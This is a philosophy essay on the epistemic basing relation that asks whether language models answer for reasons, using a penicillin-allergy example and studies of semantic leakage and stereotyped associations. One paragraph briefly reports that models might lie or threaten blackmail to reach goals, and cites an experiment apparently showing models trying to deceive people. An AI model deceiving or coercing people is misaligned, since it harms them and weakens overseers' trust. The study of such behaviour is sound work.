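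The main drawback of McCain's account is that it makes basing non-transitive. Suppose Sally infers *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*", and then infers *t* from *q* and "if *q* then *t*". Her belief in *t* rests on *q*, and her belief in *q* rests on *p*, but her belief in *t* doesn't rest on *p*, because *p* makes no difference to it once we hold *q* fixed. McCain replies that her justification for *t* still depends on her justification for *p*. This is reasonable, but it means that a mathematician never believes a theorem on the basis of the axioms, only on the basis of the last few lines of the proof.

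Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, argues that the directness requirement is far too strong. Evidence leads to belief by making something seem true to us, and we are disposed to believe what seems true. If we hold the seeming and the disposition fixed, changing the evidence makes no difference to the belief, just as the short circuit makes no difference once we fix the spark. The requirement would therefore imply that no belief is based on evidence. McCain thinks that our purposes determine which variables to include, so he could leave seemings out. But he wants to include mental states that can justify a belief, and seemings are plausibly among them.

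Flowerree also describes an employer, Chet, who correctly judges that Trayvon's job application is weak. Chet would have read the same file more generously under a white-sounding name, although he has no racist beliefs that he could call to mind. His bias affects how he interprets the evidence and what he concludes from it, but it is not one of his premises, so a list of the reasons that caused his belief would leave it out. We would have to see how he reads other applications to find it.

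### Turri: cognitive traits

According to Turri, a belief rests on a reason if and only if the reason's causing the belief manifests at least one of the person's cognitive traits. These traits are dispositions or habits of forming or keeping beliefs in certain circumstances, such as trusting our eyes, trusting what other people tell us, and following familiar patterns of inference. Turri doesn't define manifestation, but a vase's breaking manifests its fragility when it breaks because it is fragile, and not when, as in Sosa's example, a demon shatters it as it hits the floor.

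Plantinga's belief that his leg hurts does manifest one of his traits. Bondy and Carter point out in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon* that he is disposed to believe that a part of his body hurts when it does. But this trait links the pain to the belief, and Turri requires the whole causal relation between the supposed reason and the belief to manifest a trait. Plantinga has no habit of treating Sylvia's presence as a sign that he is in pain.

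Turri also uses traits to exclude direct causes that seem to have nothing to do with reasoning. In one of his examples, a brain malfunction makes Wilt's belief that the lettuce has wilted cause him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games. No other mental state comes between the two beliefs, but the first is not his reason for the second. McCain considers a similar case in which Sally's reasons support her belief but produce it through an abnormal route in her brain. He concludes that the belief is still based on those reasons, because what happens below the level of mental states doesn't matter. That is plausible if her brain reaches the usual conclusions by an unusual route, but not if she would have formed the same belief whatever her reasons had supported.

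Turri's list of traits includes bad habits, such as concluding that a street is dry because it hasn't rained, when all we know is that rain would make it wet. This is a strength of the account, since people who commit this fallacy still believe their conclusions for a reason. But it also means that a habit can be on the list whether or not it has anything to do with evidence.

Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* offers a counterexample to Turri's account. Whenever Joe believes he is late for class, he runs, and whenever he runs, he believes he is running. He therefore has a stable disposition to believe he is running when he believes he is late, but being late is not his reason for believing he is running. Turri could answer that this disposition is not cognitive, because it works through Joe's legs. Ye replies that all reasoning works through physical events, including those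 in the brain. This reply seems inadequate, because the events in Joe's brain carry out his thinking, whereas his running is something he notices. A purely mental habit would be a better counterexample.

### Wedgwood: responding to support

Turri notes that Ralph Wedgwood proposed a similar solution for reasoning in 2006. Wedgwood's version is stricter because it requires reasoning to manifest a disposition to respond to rational support. The premises must lead the thinker to the conclusion because they make it rational, not just because the thinker habitually moves from one to the other.

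This account handles all three cases. Sylvia's presence gives no support to the belief about the leg, and Joe's lateness is not what makes it rational to believe that he is running. In the butterflies case, Sally's reasons do support her belief, but she is not responding to that support.

If a premise is the reason for a conclusion only when the thinker responds to the support it provides, bad reasoning becomes hard to explain. Somebody who concludes that the street is dry because it hasn't rained has a reason for his belief, but he isn't responding to support, since there isn't any. A defender of this view could say that he is misusing a disposition that usually responds to support. We would then need to know how often a disposition can go wrong before it no longer counts as a response to support.

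### Ye: a cause of the causing

Ye thinks we should ask why a reason causes a belief, not what route the causation takes. On this account, a belief that *p* rests on a reason *R* if and only if *R* causes the belief because the person believes that *R* supports *p*. This "because" is also causal.

Ye explains the idea with Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor. The engineers who built the computer are a structuring cause, because they set it up so that moving the mouse would move the cursor. In the same way, the belief that *R* supports *p* sets up a person's mind so that *R* can trigger the belief that *p*.

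Plantinga doesn't believe that seeing Sylvia supports any conclusion about his leg, and Joe doesn't believe that being late supports the conclusion that he is running. So neither man bases his later belief on his earlier one.

Ye uses another deviant case to reject a simpler account, which would require only that *R* and the belief about support together cause the new belief. Suppose I think that the room is hot, and that this supports the conclusion that I am sweating. These thoughts excite me so much that I start to sweat, and then I notice the sweat. Both thoughts helped to cause my belief that I am sweating, but the belief is based on what I noticed.

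Ye's account has a similar problem with how the connection between premise and conclusion is set up. Suppose a juror's belief that the fingerprints support a guilty verdict upsets her so badly that she has a seizure. By chance, the seizure changes her brain so that thinking of the fingerprints makes her believe that the defendant is guilty. The fingerprints now cause her belief, and they do so because she believed that they supported it. But the seizure, not her reasoning, made the connection. Ye could require that the belief about support set up the connection "in the right way", but we were trying to explain what that phrase means.

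Ye has a good explanation of how people can believe something for a good reason and still believe it improperly. In a case Ye adapts from Turri, a detective has strong evidence that a suspect is guilty, but his only reason for thinking it strong is a tea-leaf reading. On Ye's account, the detective's belief rests on the evidence, but improperly, because he has no justification for believing that the evidence supports it.

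The same explanation covers a detective who learns that her coffee contains a drug that impairs reasoning. The fingerprints are still evidence of guilt, but she can no longer trust her judgement that they are. This is an advantage over accounts that mention only a disposition to move from the evidence to the conclusion, because learning about the drug needn't make that disposition less reliable.

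### Boghossian's taking condition and Carroll's regress

Ye's requirement develops an older proposal by Paul Boghossian. According to his taking condition, a person infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it because of that. The standard example, from *What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012), is someone who wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. The conclusion comes quickly and with little effort, but Boghossian still regards drawing it as something the person does.

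*Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) explains why a mere transition between thoughts isn't enough for inference. A gloomy man who thinks "I am having so much fun" always goes on to think "but there is so much suffering in the world". The second thought depends on the content of the first, but he doesn't infer it from the first or treat his own fun as evidence of suffering. Plantinga likewise doesn't treat Sylvia's presence as evidence about his leg.

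The best-known objection comes from a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Suppose I accept *p* and "if *p* then *q*", and am about to conclude *q*. Someone points out that I must also accept that these premises support *q*, so I add the third premise "if *p*, and if *p* then *q*, then *q*". But now I must accept that the three premises together support *q*, which gives me a fourth premise, and so on. If every inference requires another premise about support, I will never reach the conclusion.

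Boghossian considers two ways in which an inference could require further inferences. First, if we have to infer that our premises support our conclusion, then every inference requires an earlier one. He replies that in basic cases we see the support by intuition, without inferring it. Second, we might need a further inference to get from a general view about support to a particular conclusion. He replies with the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. The intention guides the player's strokes without any inference about each ball.

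Ye similarly holds that our belief in the most basic rules needs no further reason, and that the belief that the premises support the conclusion has a different causal role from a premise. *Inference and the taking condition* suggests that the problem comes from treating "taking the premises to support the conclusion" as a separate belief, and proposes that it is an aspect of believing the premises. Wright (2012) concludes instead that we should drop the taking condition.

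In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that people can make basic inferences without representing a rule. The mind is built so that thoughts of the form *p* and "if *p* then *q*" produce the thought that *q* unless something interferes. They count a transition as an inference only if it depends on the logical structure of the thoughts. On their view, someone who moves from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" without also thinking that red things are coloured is only associating the two thoughts.

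Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that counterevidence can end an inference without weakening an association. If you learn that all the yellow bananas you have ever seen were part of an elaborate prank, you will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. But the association between bananas and yellow will weaken only if you repeatedly encounter one without the other.

Their reply to Carroll is convincing, because any reasoner must at some point draw a conclusion without consulting another premise. But their view is demanding, because much everyday reasoning moves from one thought to another without stating the connection, and they count this as inference only if some mental state represents the connection anyway.

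### Children, animals and things we have forgotten

Another objection is that the taking condition requires too much of children and animals. In one of Boghossian's examples, a boy called Jack is looking for his friend Jill in a game of hide and seek. He notices her bicycle propped against a tree and concludes that she is behind a different one, since she wouldn't have left it where it would give her away. He may be too young to think about whether premises support conclusions, but he seems to have a good reason for his belief.

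Adults, too, can believe something without thinking that their reasons for it are good. Bondy and Carter point out that most of us believe the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 without knowing what our reasons are, so we can hardly have a view about whether they are good.

Experimental evidence also suggests that people can reason without noticing it. In a study by Reverberi and colleagues that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe, participants read a sentence of the form "if *p* then *q*" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then showed them *p* for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to see consciously. This made participants quicker to process *q*. When the experimenters flashed *q* instead, participants were no quicker to process *p*. So the effect followed the direction of the valid inference, which a simple association between *p* and *q* would not explain.

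Boghossian answers that in quick or childish reasoning the taking is tacit. He counts Jack's thought as an inference but excludes what animals do. One of his examples is the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest but stops doing so for animals it has learned are harmless. He says that inference in his sense requires control over one's thoughts and responsibility for them, which he doubts animals have.

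Ye makes the requirement easier to meet. A child can meet it without the concept of evidence, by having a thought like "if this, then that" or an awareness of the connection that the child can't put into words. Ye accepts that some two-year-olds may have neither. Their experience of a table would then cause them to believe there is a table in much the same way as Joe's lateness causes him to believe he is running, and the belief would not be properly based on the experience.

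That is a serious drawback, since a two-year-old who sees a table seems to have as good a reason as anyone to believe it is there. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies argues more generally that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference, and that we can understand inference without it.

### The penicillin case: does each premise make a difference?

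In the penicillin case, deleting the line about the allergy reverses the advice, whether the model combines the facts about the patient and the drug or only reacts to the word "allergic".

Deleting the line about the patient's allergy is a flawed test of whether the model's refusal rests on it. Under McCain's definitions, an intervention on the allergy must affect the answer only through the allergy, but deleting the line also removes the word "allergic", which may affect the answer by itself. We would have to change the facts and keep the word, for example by saying that the patient's sister has the allergy. If the model still refuses, the patient's allergy is not a direct cause of the refusal, and the refusal doesn't rest on it.

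A model might also correctly register that the patient is allergic to penicillin but then refuse every drug, related or not. The allergy then directly causes the refusal. But the allergy is a reason to withhold amoxicillin only because amoxicillin is a penicillin, so McCain can count that fact among the reasons too. That fact makes no difference here, since the model would have refused any drug, and the refusal therefore fails his second condition. So his account needs evidence that each premise makes a difference, including premises that are not in the note.

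The meaning of "direct" is less clear in a network with many layers. If our variables are only the prompt and the answer, every word that affects the answer is a direct cause. If we also include all the numbers that one layer passes to the next as variables, nothing before that layer is a direct cause, because fixing those numbers fixes the probabilities of the next token. In most current models, each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers can read, so an early layer can affect the answer without the layers in between changing its contribution. But a shorter route isn't necessarily more rational, since a crude association might need fewer steps than a careful inference.

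McCain wants variables at the level of beliefs and perceptions, not neurons. For a model, we must first find internal states that stand for beliefs like "this patient is allergic to penicillin". If the model then writes "amoxicillin is a penicillin, so this patient should avoid it" before answering, that sentence may determine the answer regardless of what was in the note. The answer would then be based on the sentence but not on the allergy, because McCain's basing relation is not transitive.

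### The penicillin case: is word association a cognitive trait?

On Turri's account, the allergy would be the model's reason for refusing only if the route from the allergy to the refusal manifested one of the model's cognitive traits. If we treat the refusal as a kind of belief, a stable habit of refusing drugs whenever the word "allergic" appears seems to fit his definition of a trait. Training put the habit there and it works the same way every time, so it is not a random fault like Wilt's. Turri also counts fallacious habits as traits, so we can't exclude this one for being unreasonable.

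Turri says that if Plantinga did habitually trust that Sylvia's presence meant he was in pain, it would be plausible that his belief about his leg was based on seeing her.

The word "trust" suggests a way to exclude mere association. Boghossian's gloomy man has a stable habit, but he doesn't trust that his fun indicates suffering. If a cognitive trait must involve treating one thing as a sign of another, neither his habit nor the model's association need count as one. But Turri's definition doesn't mention this requirement, and adding it would bring his account close to the taking condition.

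A better defence is to ask what triggers the habit. The model refuses because the note mentions an allergy, not because this patient has one. If the habit is a cognitive trait, the model does refuse for a reason, but it is a bad reason and differs from the one stated in its answer. To apply Turri's account, we would therefore need to know how general the habit is, in particular whether it depends on who has the allergy and which drug the doctor asks about.

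### The penicillin case: support and responsibility

Wedgwood's account excludes the crude association more easily, because the model would refuse just as readily if the allergy didn't support refusing. The account would require a general disposition to respond to support, whether the note mentions penicillin, kidney disease or another medicine. A model that got every note right through separate associations would therefore not qualify.

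For Ye, the model must have something like a belief that penicillin allergies count against amoxicillin, and this belief must be why the allergy leads to the refusal. It isn't enough that the model agrees with the statement when the doctor asks, because training could have produced both that agreement and a separate habit of refusing after "allergic". The agreement would then not explain the refusal. We would need to know whether the allergy would stop affecting the advice if the model no longer treated it as a reason to avoid the drug.

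Boghossian's account requires the same kind of taking, as well as control and responsibility. He explicitly excludes computers because we hold their designers, builders or users responsible for what they do, not the machines. In his sense, the model doesn't infer that the patient should avoid amoxicillin even if it combines all the facts correctly, and no experiment on how it responds to the note could change that.

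## Can a language model have a reason for its answer?

Boghossian denies that what computers do is inference, which threatens the comparison between a language model and Davidson's climber. The climber's slip is deviant because his wish to be rid of the weight could instead have led him to let go for that reason. If a language model never answers for a reason, its causal chains can't be deviant, because there is no normal case for them to deviate from. The patient's allergy would be only a cause of the model's refusal, and it would be pointless to ask whether the model had combined the facts or only reacted to the word "allergic".

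*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) claims that acting for a reason requires some cognitive relation to that reason, probably one no weaker than belief. On this view, a model can refuse amoxicillin for the reason that the patient is allergic only if it has something like the belief that the patient is allergic.

### Beliefs

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) divide the question of whether models have beliefs into whether they have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

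They think the answer to the first question is yes. They go through the leading theories of representation and argue that models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models write, and mirror the structure of what they represent. Training also selects for these states, much as evolution selects for useful perceptions. Their main example is a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model's next move changed accordingly.

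A state that represents something must also be able to misrepresent it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a frog whose brain responds to flies and sometimes to bees. The response to a bee is a mistake only if the brain state has the function of detecting flies. An account of reasons has to allow for such mistakes because people often act on false beliefs. A model that mistakes the sister's allergy for the patient's may still be refusing the drug for a reason, but only if one of its states misrepresents the patient as allergic.

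Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided about whether language models have dispositions to act. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. Coding agents, which are models that write and run software, seem to qualify because they break a task into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied answers.

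*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models behave coherently enough that describing them as having beliefs predicts their behavior well, although this was not always true of early models. Philosophers may still disagree about whether these models have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that systems built on language models count as believers under many theories of belief, including some that consider only how a system is disposed to behave and process information. Psychofunctionalists, who model their account of belief on human psychology, may refuse to count these systems as believers because their internal workings are so different from those of humans.

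The suggestion that each conversation has its own agent seems sufficient for the penicillin case. The model has to treat the patient as allergic from the time it reads the note until it gives its advice, but it needn't remember the patient next week. Instability within a conversation still matters, because if rewording the doctor's question changes the advice while the medical facts stay the same, something besides the allergy must be affecting the advice.

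### Causes and other minds

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen (2026) argues that models lack a kind of understanding that many reasons require. He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that no system can learn what causes what from correlations alone.

Tiehen's example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836. The probability of rain on a given day was 71 per cent higher if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think drought led people to pray and also tended to come before rain. If so, praying for rain would not have helped. But the correlation would be the same if prayer had brought the rain. In Pearl's view, a system can choose between these two explanations only if it starts with some assumptions about causes.

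Tiehen argues that standard language models learn only correlations, so they don't understand causes. Since we understand beliefs and desires partly through what they cause, models don't understand minds either. Making an assertion involves intending to affect what somebody believes, so models can't assert anything. Similarly, a church's chatbot that wrote a prayer for rain in all the right circumstances would not be praying.

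Tiehen takes no position on whether models have intentions. His argument therefore allows that a model could have reasons in arithmetic, which doesn't depend on causes or minds. It is a bigger problem for the penicillin case, where the allergy counts against amoxicillin only because the drug could cause a reaction. If Tiehen is right, a model might learn that refusals go with mentions of allergies without understanding why.

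The argument's weak point is the claim that models learn only from correlations. Much of what they read consists of people explaining causes and reporting experiments. Developers also train models on the results of their own attempts, for example by rewarding a model when a program confirms that its code works. This is closer to running an experiment than to studying records of past events. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view is controversial, and says that if models regularly appeared to lie or threaten blackmail to achieve their goals, this would be much better evidence of a theory of mind than test scores. He mentions one experiment, by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, that appears to show models trying to deceive people, but leaves it for further research.

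### Commitments

The American philosopher Robert Brandom treats giving a reason as a move in a social practice. Muhammad explains in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* that someone who asserts a claim commits to it, and others may hold them to its consequences. A speaker can lose their entitlement to a claim if it conflicts with something else they accept. What follows from a claim depends on what else one accepts. For example, "it's red" suggests that a raspberry is ripe but that a blackberry isn't.

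Muhammad tested Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, against this standard by asking whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model preferred regulation to a ban, partly because AI companions can provide "genuine comfort". Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model agreed that such findings would contradict the supposed benefits and make a ban easier to defend, but it never said its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described how to revise a view without clearly revising its own.

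This is one short exchange, as Muhammad acknowledges, and people often fail to withdraw their claims too. The model's caution may also be innocent, since Muhammad had made up the studies and a careful person might have said only what would follow if they were real.

Other writers think no conversation could show that a model undertakes commitments. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that models conform to regularities in how people reason without responding to the norms behind them, so they only simulate assertion. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that commitment requires states that mean something to the system itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it. Similarly, Keshet argues, a model that generates several explanations and selects the most common one does not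 understand them as competing reasons.

Keshet bases this partly on the fact that models learn statistical patterns in text and choose each token from a probability distribution. Millière and Buckner warn against a similar argument, which they call the redescription fallacy. Training a model to predict the next token doesn't mean that predicting tokens is all it does. A complete description of the neurons firing in a doctor's brain wouldn't mention reasons either, but we don't conclude that doctors have none.

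Being committed to a reason is also different from acting for it, which was the issue with the climber. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) emphasises that, for Brandom, commitments and entitlements are social achievements that depend on people assessing one another. The corrupt minister who defends her sugar tax by citing childhood obesity is committed to that defence, and her opponents can hold her to it, even though she introduced the tax to help her husband's company. Conversely, people can act for reasons they never tell anyone. So whether a model can undertake commitments matters a great deal for who should answer for its advice, but it doesn't settle whether the allergy led to that advice in the right way.

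### Reasoning as behaviour

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, set a much lower standard. They describe reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that it can be purely behavioural. Models learn to imitate people who think aloud, then use their own intermediate steps to find and correct mistakes. Understanding helps but isn't required, just as people can use a shortcut without knowing why it works. Kempt and Lavie accept that this kind of reasoning is brittle, because one wrong step can make all the later steps wrong.

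This is a sensible way to use the word "reasoning", but it doesn't help with the penicillin case, where both routes lead to the same behaviour. If reasoning is only behaviour, we can't distinguish the two routes without seeing how the model handles other notes.

*Against Coercion* (2026) does consider other situations. It borrows a standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who call an agent weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least one alternative situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. The paper suggests that current models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons. But a model's behaviour in a single alternative situation is weak evidence of this, because even the model that reacts to a word will approve amoxicillin once the doctor deletes the line about the allergy, and from the outside this looks like recognising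 that there is no longer a reason to refuse.

Millière and Buckner explain that the two sides often mean different things by reasoning. On demanding accounts, such as Boghossian's, a model that has no beliefs can't reason. On naturalistic accounts, whether a model reasons depends on what kind of computation leads from one representation to another. Nicholas Shea, for example, distinguishes computations that depend on their particular content, such as producing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", from procedures that work the same way whatever the content. Millière and Buckner consider the case for reasoning in models "somewhat tenuous" on the demanding accounts and increasingly suggestive on the naturalistic ones.

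Shea's distinction is useful, but it doesn't quite separate good reasons from deviant causes. The pharmacist who goes straight from the allergy to the refusal takes a very specific step for a good reason, while a rule of refusing every drug to anyone whose note mentions an allergy is more general and much worse. People also mix both kinds of thinking. Millière and Buckner note that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable, and that models are too.

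### Functional reasons

We can describe the difference between the two routes in the penicillin case without first deciding what counts as a belief. We will call a consideration a functional reason for a model's output if it has had rational uptake, meaning that it affected the output through its content and its bearing on the question. This definition leaves open whether the model believes anything, whether it is conscious and whether anyone could hold it responsible. According to Millière and Buckner, David Chalmers has made a similar proposal about belief. He suggests looking in models for "generalized propositional attitudes", which need not share every feature of human belief and desire.

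The idea of a deviant causal chain requires only functional reasons. A chain is deviant in comparison with a normal one, and the normal one doesn't have to involve a mind. A vase can break because it is fragile or because a demon shatters it, and Armstrong's disordered computer can print the right result by the wrong procedure. Similarly, an allergy in a patient's note can lead a model to refuse because it makes the drug dangerous for that patient, or because the note contains a certain word. Keshet could accept this difference and still decline to call the allergy the model's reason.

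One objection is that functional reasons are too easy to have. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold, and the cold is a good reason to turn it on. Goldstein and Levinstein face a similar objection, since even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of their conditions to some degree. They reply that language models meet them to a higher degree, and the same reply works here. The thermostat responds only to the temperature, so it would heat an empty house with every window open. A model that stops advising against amoxicillin when told that the allergy was recorded by mistake responds to more of the facts that bear on its answer. There may be no precise point at which a system responds to enough of them.

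A more serious objection is that "through its content and its bearing" is no clearer than Davidson's "in the right way". The definition doesn't solve his problem, but it does give us two things to look for: the advice should change when the support for it changes, and this should happen because the model combines the relevant facts.

Most of the accounts of basing still hold on this reading. McCain's and Turri's do, because internal causes and stable habits need not be conscious, though both keep their earlier difficulties with the penicillin case. Wedgwood's fits best, because a disposition to respond to support is almost exactly what a functional reason requires.

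Ye's account needs a state that functions as a belief about support. This is a fairly small change, since Ye already makes a similar allowance for children. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference needs no change in principle, because it already concerns processes within a mind rather than something a person does. However, a model's representations would need a sentence-like structure. Boghossian's full account does not apply to functional reasons, because it requires responsibility, and a functional reason doesn't make anyone responsible. Lehrer's suggestion that a belief can rest on an argument that plays no part in causing it does not apply either, because a functional reason must affect the output.

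### The argument from mathematical proof

Models' achievements may already show that they respond to reasons. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, it says that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than when they are most focused. 杨 reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026) that the proof covers every dimension and depends on a new auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and the next day had a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

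Surface association is a poor explanation for the model's proof. Mathematicians had proved only special cases, so the model had no general proof to copy. A single bad step can invalidate a long proof, and combining phrases that often occur together in mathematical papers rarely produces a valid argument. The model must somehow have kept track of which steps followed from which.

Trial and error might explain some of the success. A system that makes many attempts and discards the failures can end up with a valid proof even if it is bad at judging which steps follow. OpenAI had released a large set of earlier results on 6 October, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given the model, so the model failed far more often than it succeeded. But each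 result took only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. If the local smoothing proof took anything like that much computing, blind search can't plausibly explain it, because there are far too many possible steps to try.

The proof is therefore good evidence that the model can respond to mathematical support in general, but much weaker evidence about why it wrote any particular step. Lean checks whether each step follows from what came before, so a step that passes has a normative reason. The model might still have written that step because similar lines come next in many published proofs. Lean would accept it either way, just as the doctor would accept the advice about amoxicillin. Human mathematicians also guess a step from its resemblance to others and justify it later.

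Success in mathematics does not guarantee that a model will respond to reasons elsewhere. Millière and Buckner report that models capable of solving advanced mathematical problems could still fail variations on the trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A model that can combine premises correctly may still base its answer on a familiar phrase in the question.

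## Can a word change an answer by association alone?

When OpenAI's GPT-4o was told that a man likes yellow and asked to complete the sentence "He works as a", it wrote "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage, where a word in the prompt makes related things more likely to appear in the answer even though it is irrelevant to the question. American school buses are yellow, but liking yellow is no evidence of what this man does for a living. The same model wrote that a man who likes koalas eats eucalyptus leaves, and it suggested blueberry pancakes when asked for a recipe to make in a blue pan.

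### The leak rate

One odd answer proves little, because the model might have given it without the word. Gonen and colleagues therefore pair each prompt with a control prompt that leaves the word out. For koalas, the test prompt is "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" and the control is "His favorite food is". A separate program measures which answer is closer in meaning to "koalas". The pair scores 1 if the test answer is closer, 0 if the control answer is closer, and 0.5 if they tie. The leak rate is the average score as a percentage.

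If mentioning koalas made no difference, either answer would be equally likely to be the one closer to "koalas", so the average rate would be 50%. Across 109 prompts and 13 models from the GPT and Llama families, the rates ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and the program that measured similarity. Two people who didn't know the experiment's purpose also compared the answers. For the largest Llama model, their judgements gave a rate of 67%, slightly below the programs' 71% to 77%.

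A leak rate of 70% can mean that the word affected only about 40% of the answers. If the other 60% were left to chance, half of them would still count as leaks. The rate also ignores how much closer an answer is to the word, so making a man who likes green a landscape architect counts as much as the school bus example.

### When somebody else likes koalas

In these examples, the model may be inferring other facts about a person from his tastes rather than merely associating words, since somebody who likes yellow might enjoy driving a yellow bus. The model would then have a reason for its answer, though a poor one.

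Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this reading in *Guilt by Association*. They wrote 246 prompts about a single person, such as "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is", and then changed the second name: "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". A model that was building a profile of Henry would have no reason to use it to answer a question about Michael.

Changing the name made little difference. The leak rate stayed above 50% in all nine models, and in four it was higher when the names differed than when they matched. Eight were small open models with three to eight billion parameters, and the ninth was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The leak rate measures how often an answer shifts, not how far, so the mention of Henry's koalas could still shift the answer about Michael's dinner less than the answer about Henry's. A second experiment, on gender, measured the size of the effect.

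To test this, Chen and colleagues collected 124 places, jobs, activities and other things that people stereotypically link to women or to men. In some prompts a person engages with the thing ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In others the thing is only part of the scene ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). The matching controls mention "some store" or a walk down the street. Every prompt ends with a question about the person's likely gender.

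When something linked to women merely appeared in the scene, the share of answers that said the person was female rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all 124 items, incidental contact with a stereotyped place or thing, such as walking past it, had on average 73% of the effect of engaging with it.

The researchers also looked at the probabilities of the next token, before the model had written anything. They did this for four base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been through the later training that makes a model follow instructions. After a sentence like the one about the cosmetics store, they compared the odds of a female word such as "she" against a male word such as "he":

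shift = log(*P*(female) / *P*(male)) with the stereotyped item − log(*P*(female) / *P*(male)) in the control

Reversing the sign for items linked to men makes a positive number always mean a shift towards the stereotype. The average shift was 0.81 when the person engaged with the item and 0.66, or 81% as large, when the item was only in the scene. A shift of 0.66 nearly doubles the odds of the stereotyped word. Neutral control items, such as a coffee shop, also moved the odds slightly towards "she", but this largely cancels out when the average includes both items linked to men and items linked to women.

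This is the clearest case so far of an answer that depends counterfactually on something that isn't a reason for it. The answer about Michael changes if we delete the mention of Henry's koalas. But Henry's liking for koalas doesn't bear on what Michael eats, so it isn't even a normative reason for the answer and can't have affected the answer by supporting it.

A deviant causal chain starts from a consideration that supports the output, as the allergy does in the penicillin case, so this effect is not strictly an example of one. But the experiment shows that models have the kind of link that a deviant chain would need. Moving the koalas from Michael to Henry is like moving the allergy from the patient to the patient's sister, and in these short prompts the word kept most, but not all, of its effect after the move. Shopping at the store had a larger effect than walking past it, so the models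 may have taken some account of who did what. But "shopped" may also just have a stronger association with cosmetics than "walked past".

### Could the word be weak evidence?

Writers choose details for a purpose. If a novelist has a character walk past a cosmetics store, a reader may reasonably treat the choice of shop as a clue to the character's sex, and a model trained to predict text should do the same. Some of Chen and colleagues' sentences also describe events that are themselves weak evidence of a person's sex. In one, someone sees an online advertisement for the store, and advertisers often target one sex. In another, someone mentions a friend who does a job stereotyped as male or female, and people tend to have more friends of their own sex.

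But weak evidence should have a weak effect. By Bayes' theorem, evidence should multiply the odds of a hypothesis by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For items linked to women, merely placing the item in the scene multiplied the odds of a female word by between 2.3 and 2.8, depending on the model. This would be justified only if women were more than twice as likely as men to walk past a cosmetics store or drive past a billboard about weddings. That is hard to believe of real people. It might be true of fictional characters, and the base models were only continuing a text, which could have been fiction. However, the rise to 34.8% includes prompts that asked outright for the person's likely gender, and fiction is a poor guide to that.

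Idioms are harder to explain as clues, because a writer who uses "cold feet" to mean nerves tells us nothing about feet. In one of Gonen and colleagues' prompts, a woman gets cold feet when it is her turn to speak, and the next day she stays at home because she has hurt part of her body. GPT-4o answered that it was her ankle. In another, a woman gives a man the green light for a project, and the next day he sends out invitations by mail. GPT-3.5 described the envelopes as bright green.

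Pronouns give a similar result. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026), five open models chose "he" or "she" for one person, such as a mechanic, after a sentence that used a pronoun for someone else, such as the mechanic's customer. The researchers relied on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of conversation, in which speakers build on shared assumptions. The first sentence adds the customer's gender to those assumptions but nothing about the mechanic's. Yet in most of the models, the customer's pronoun predicted the choice better than anything else the researchers measured, including job stereotypes. Unrelated sentences without pronouns generally had less effect.

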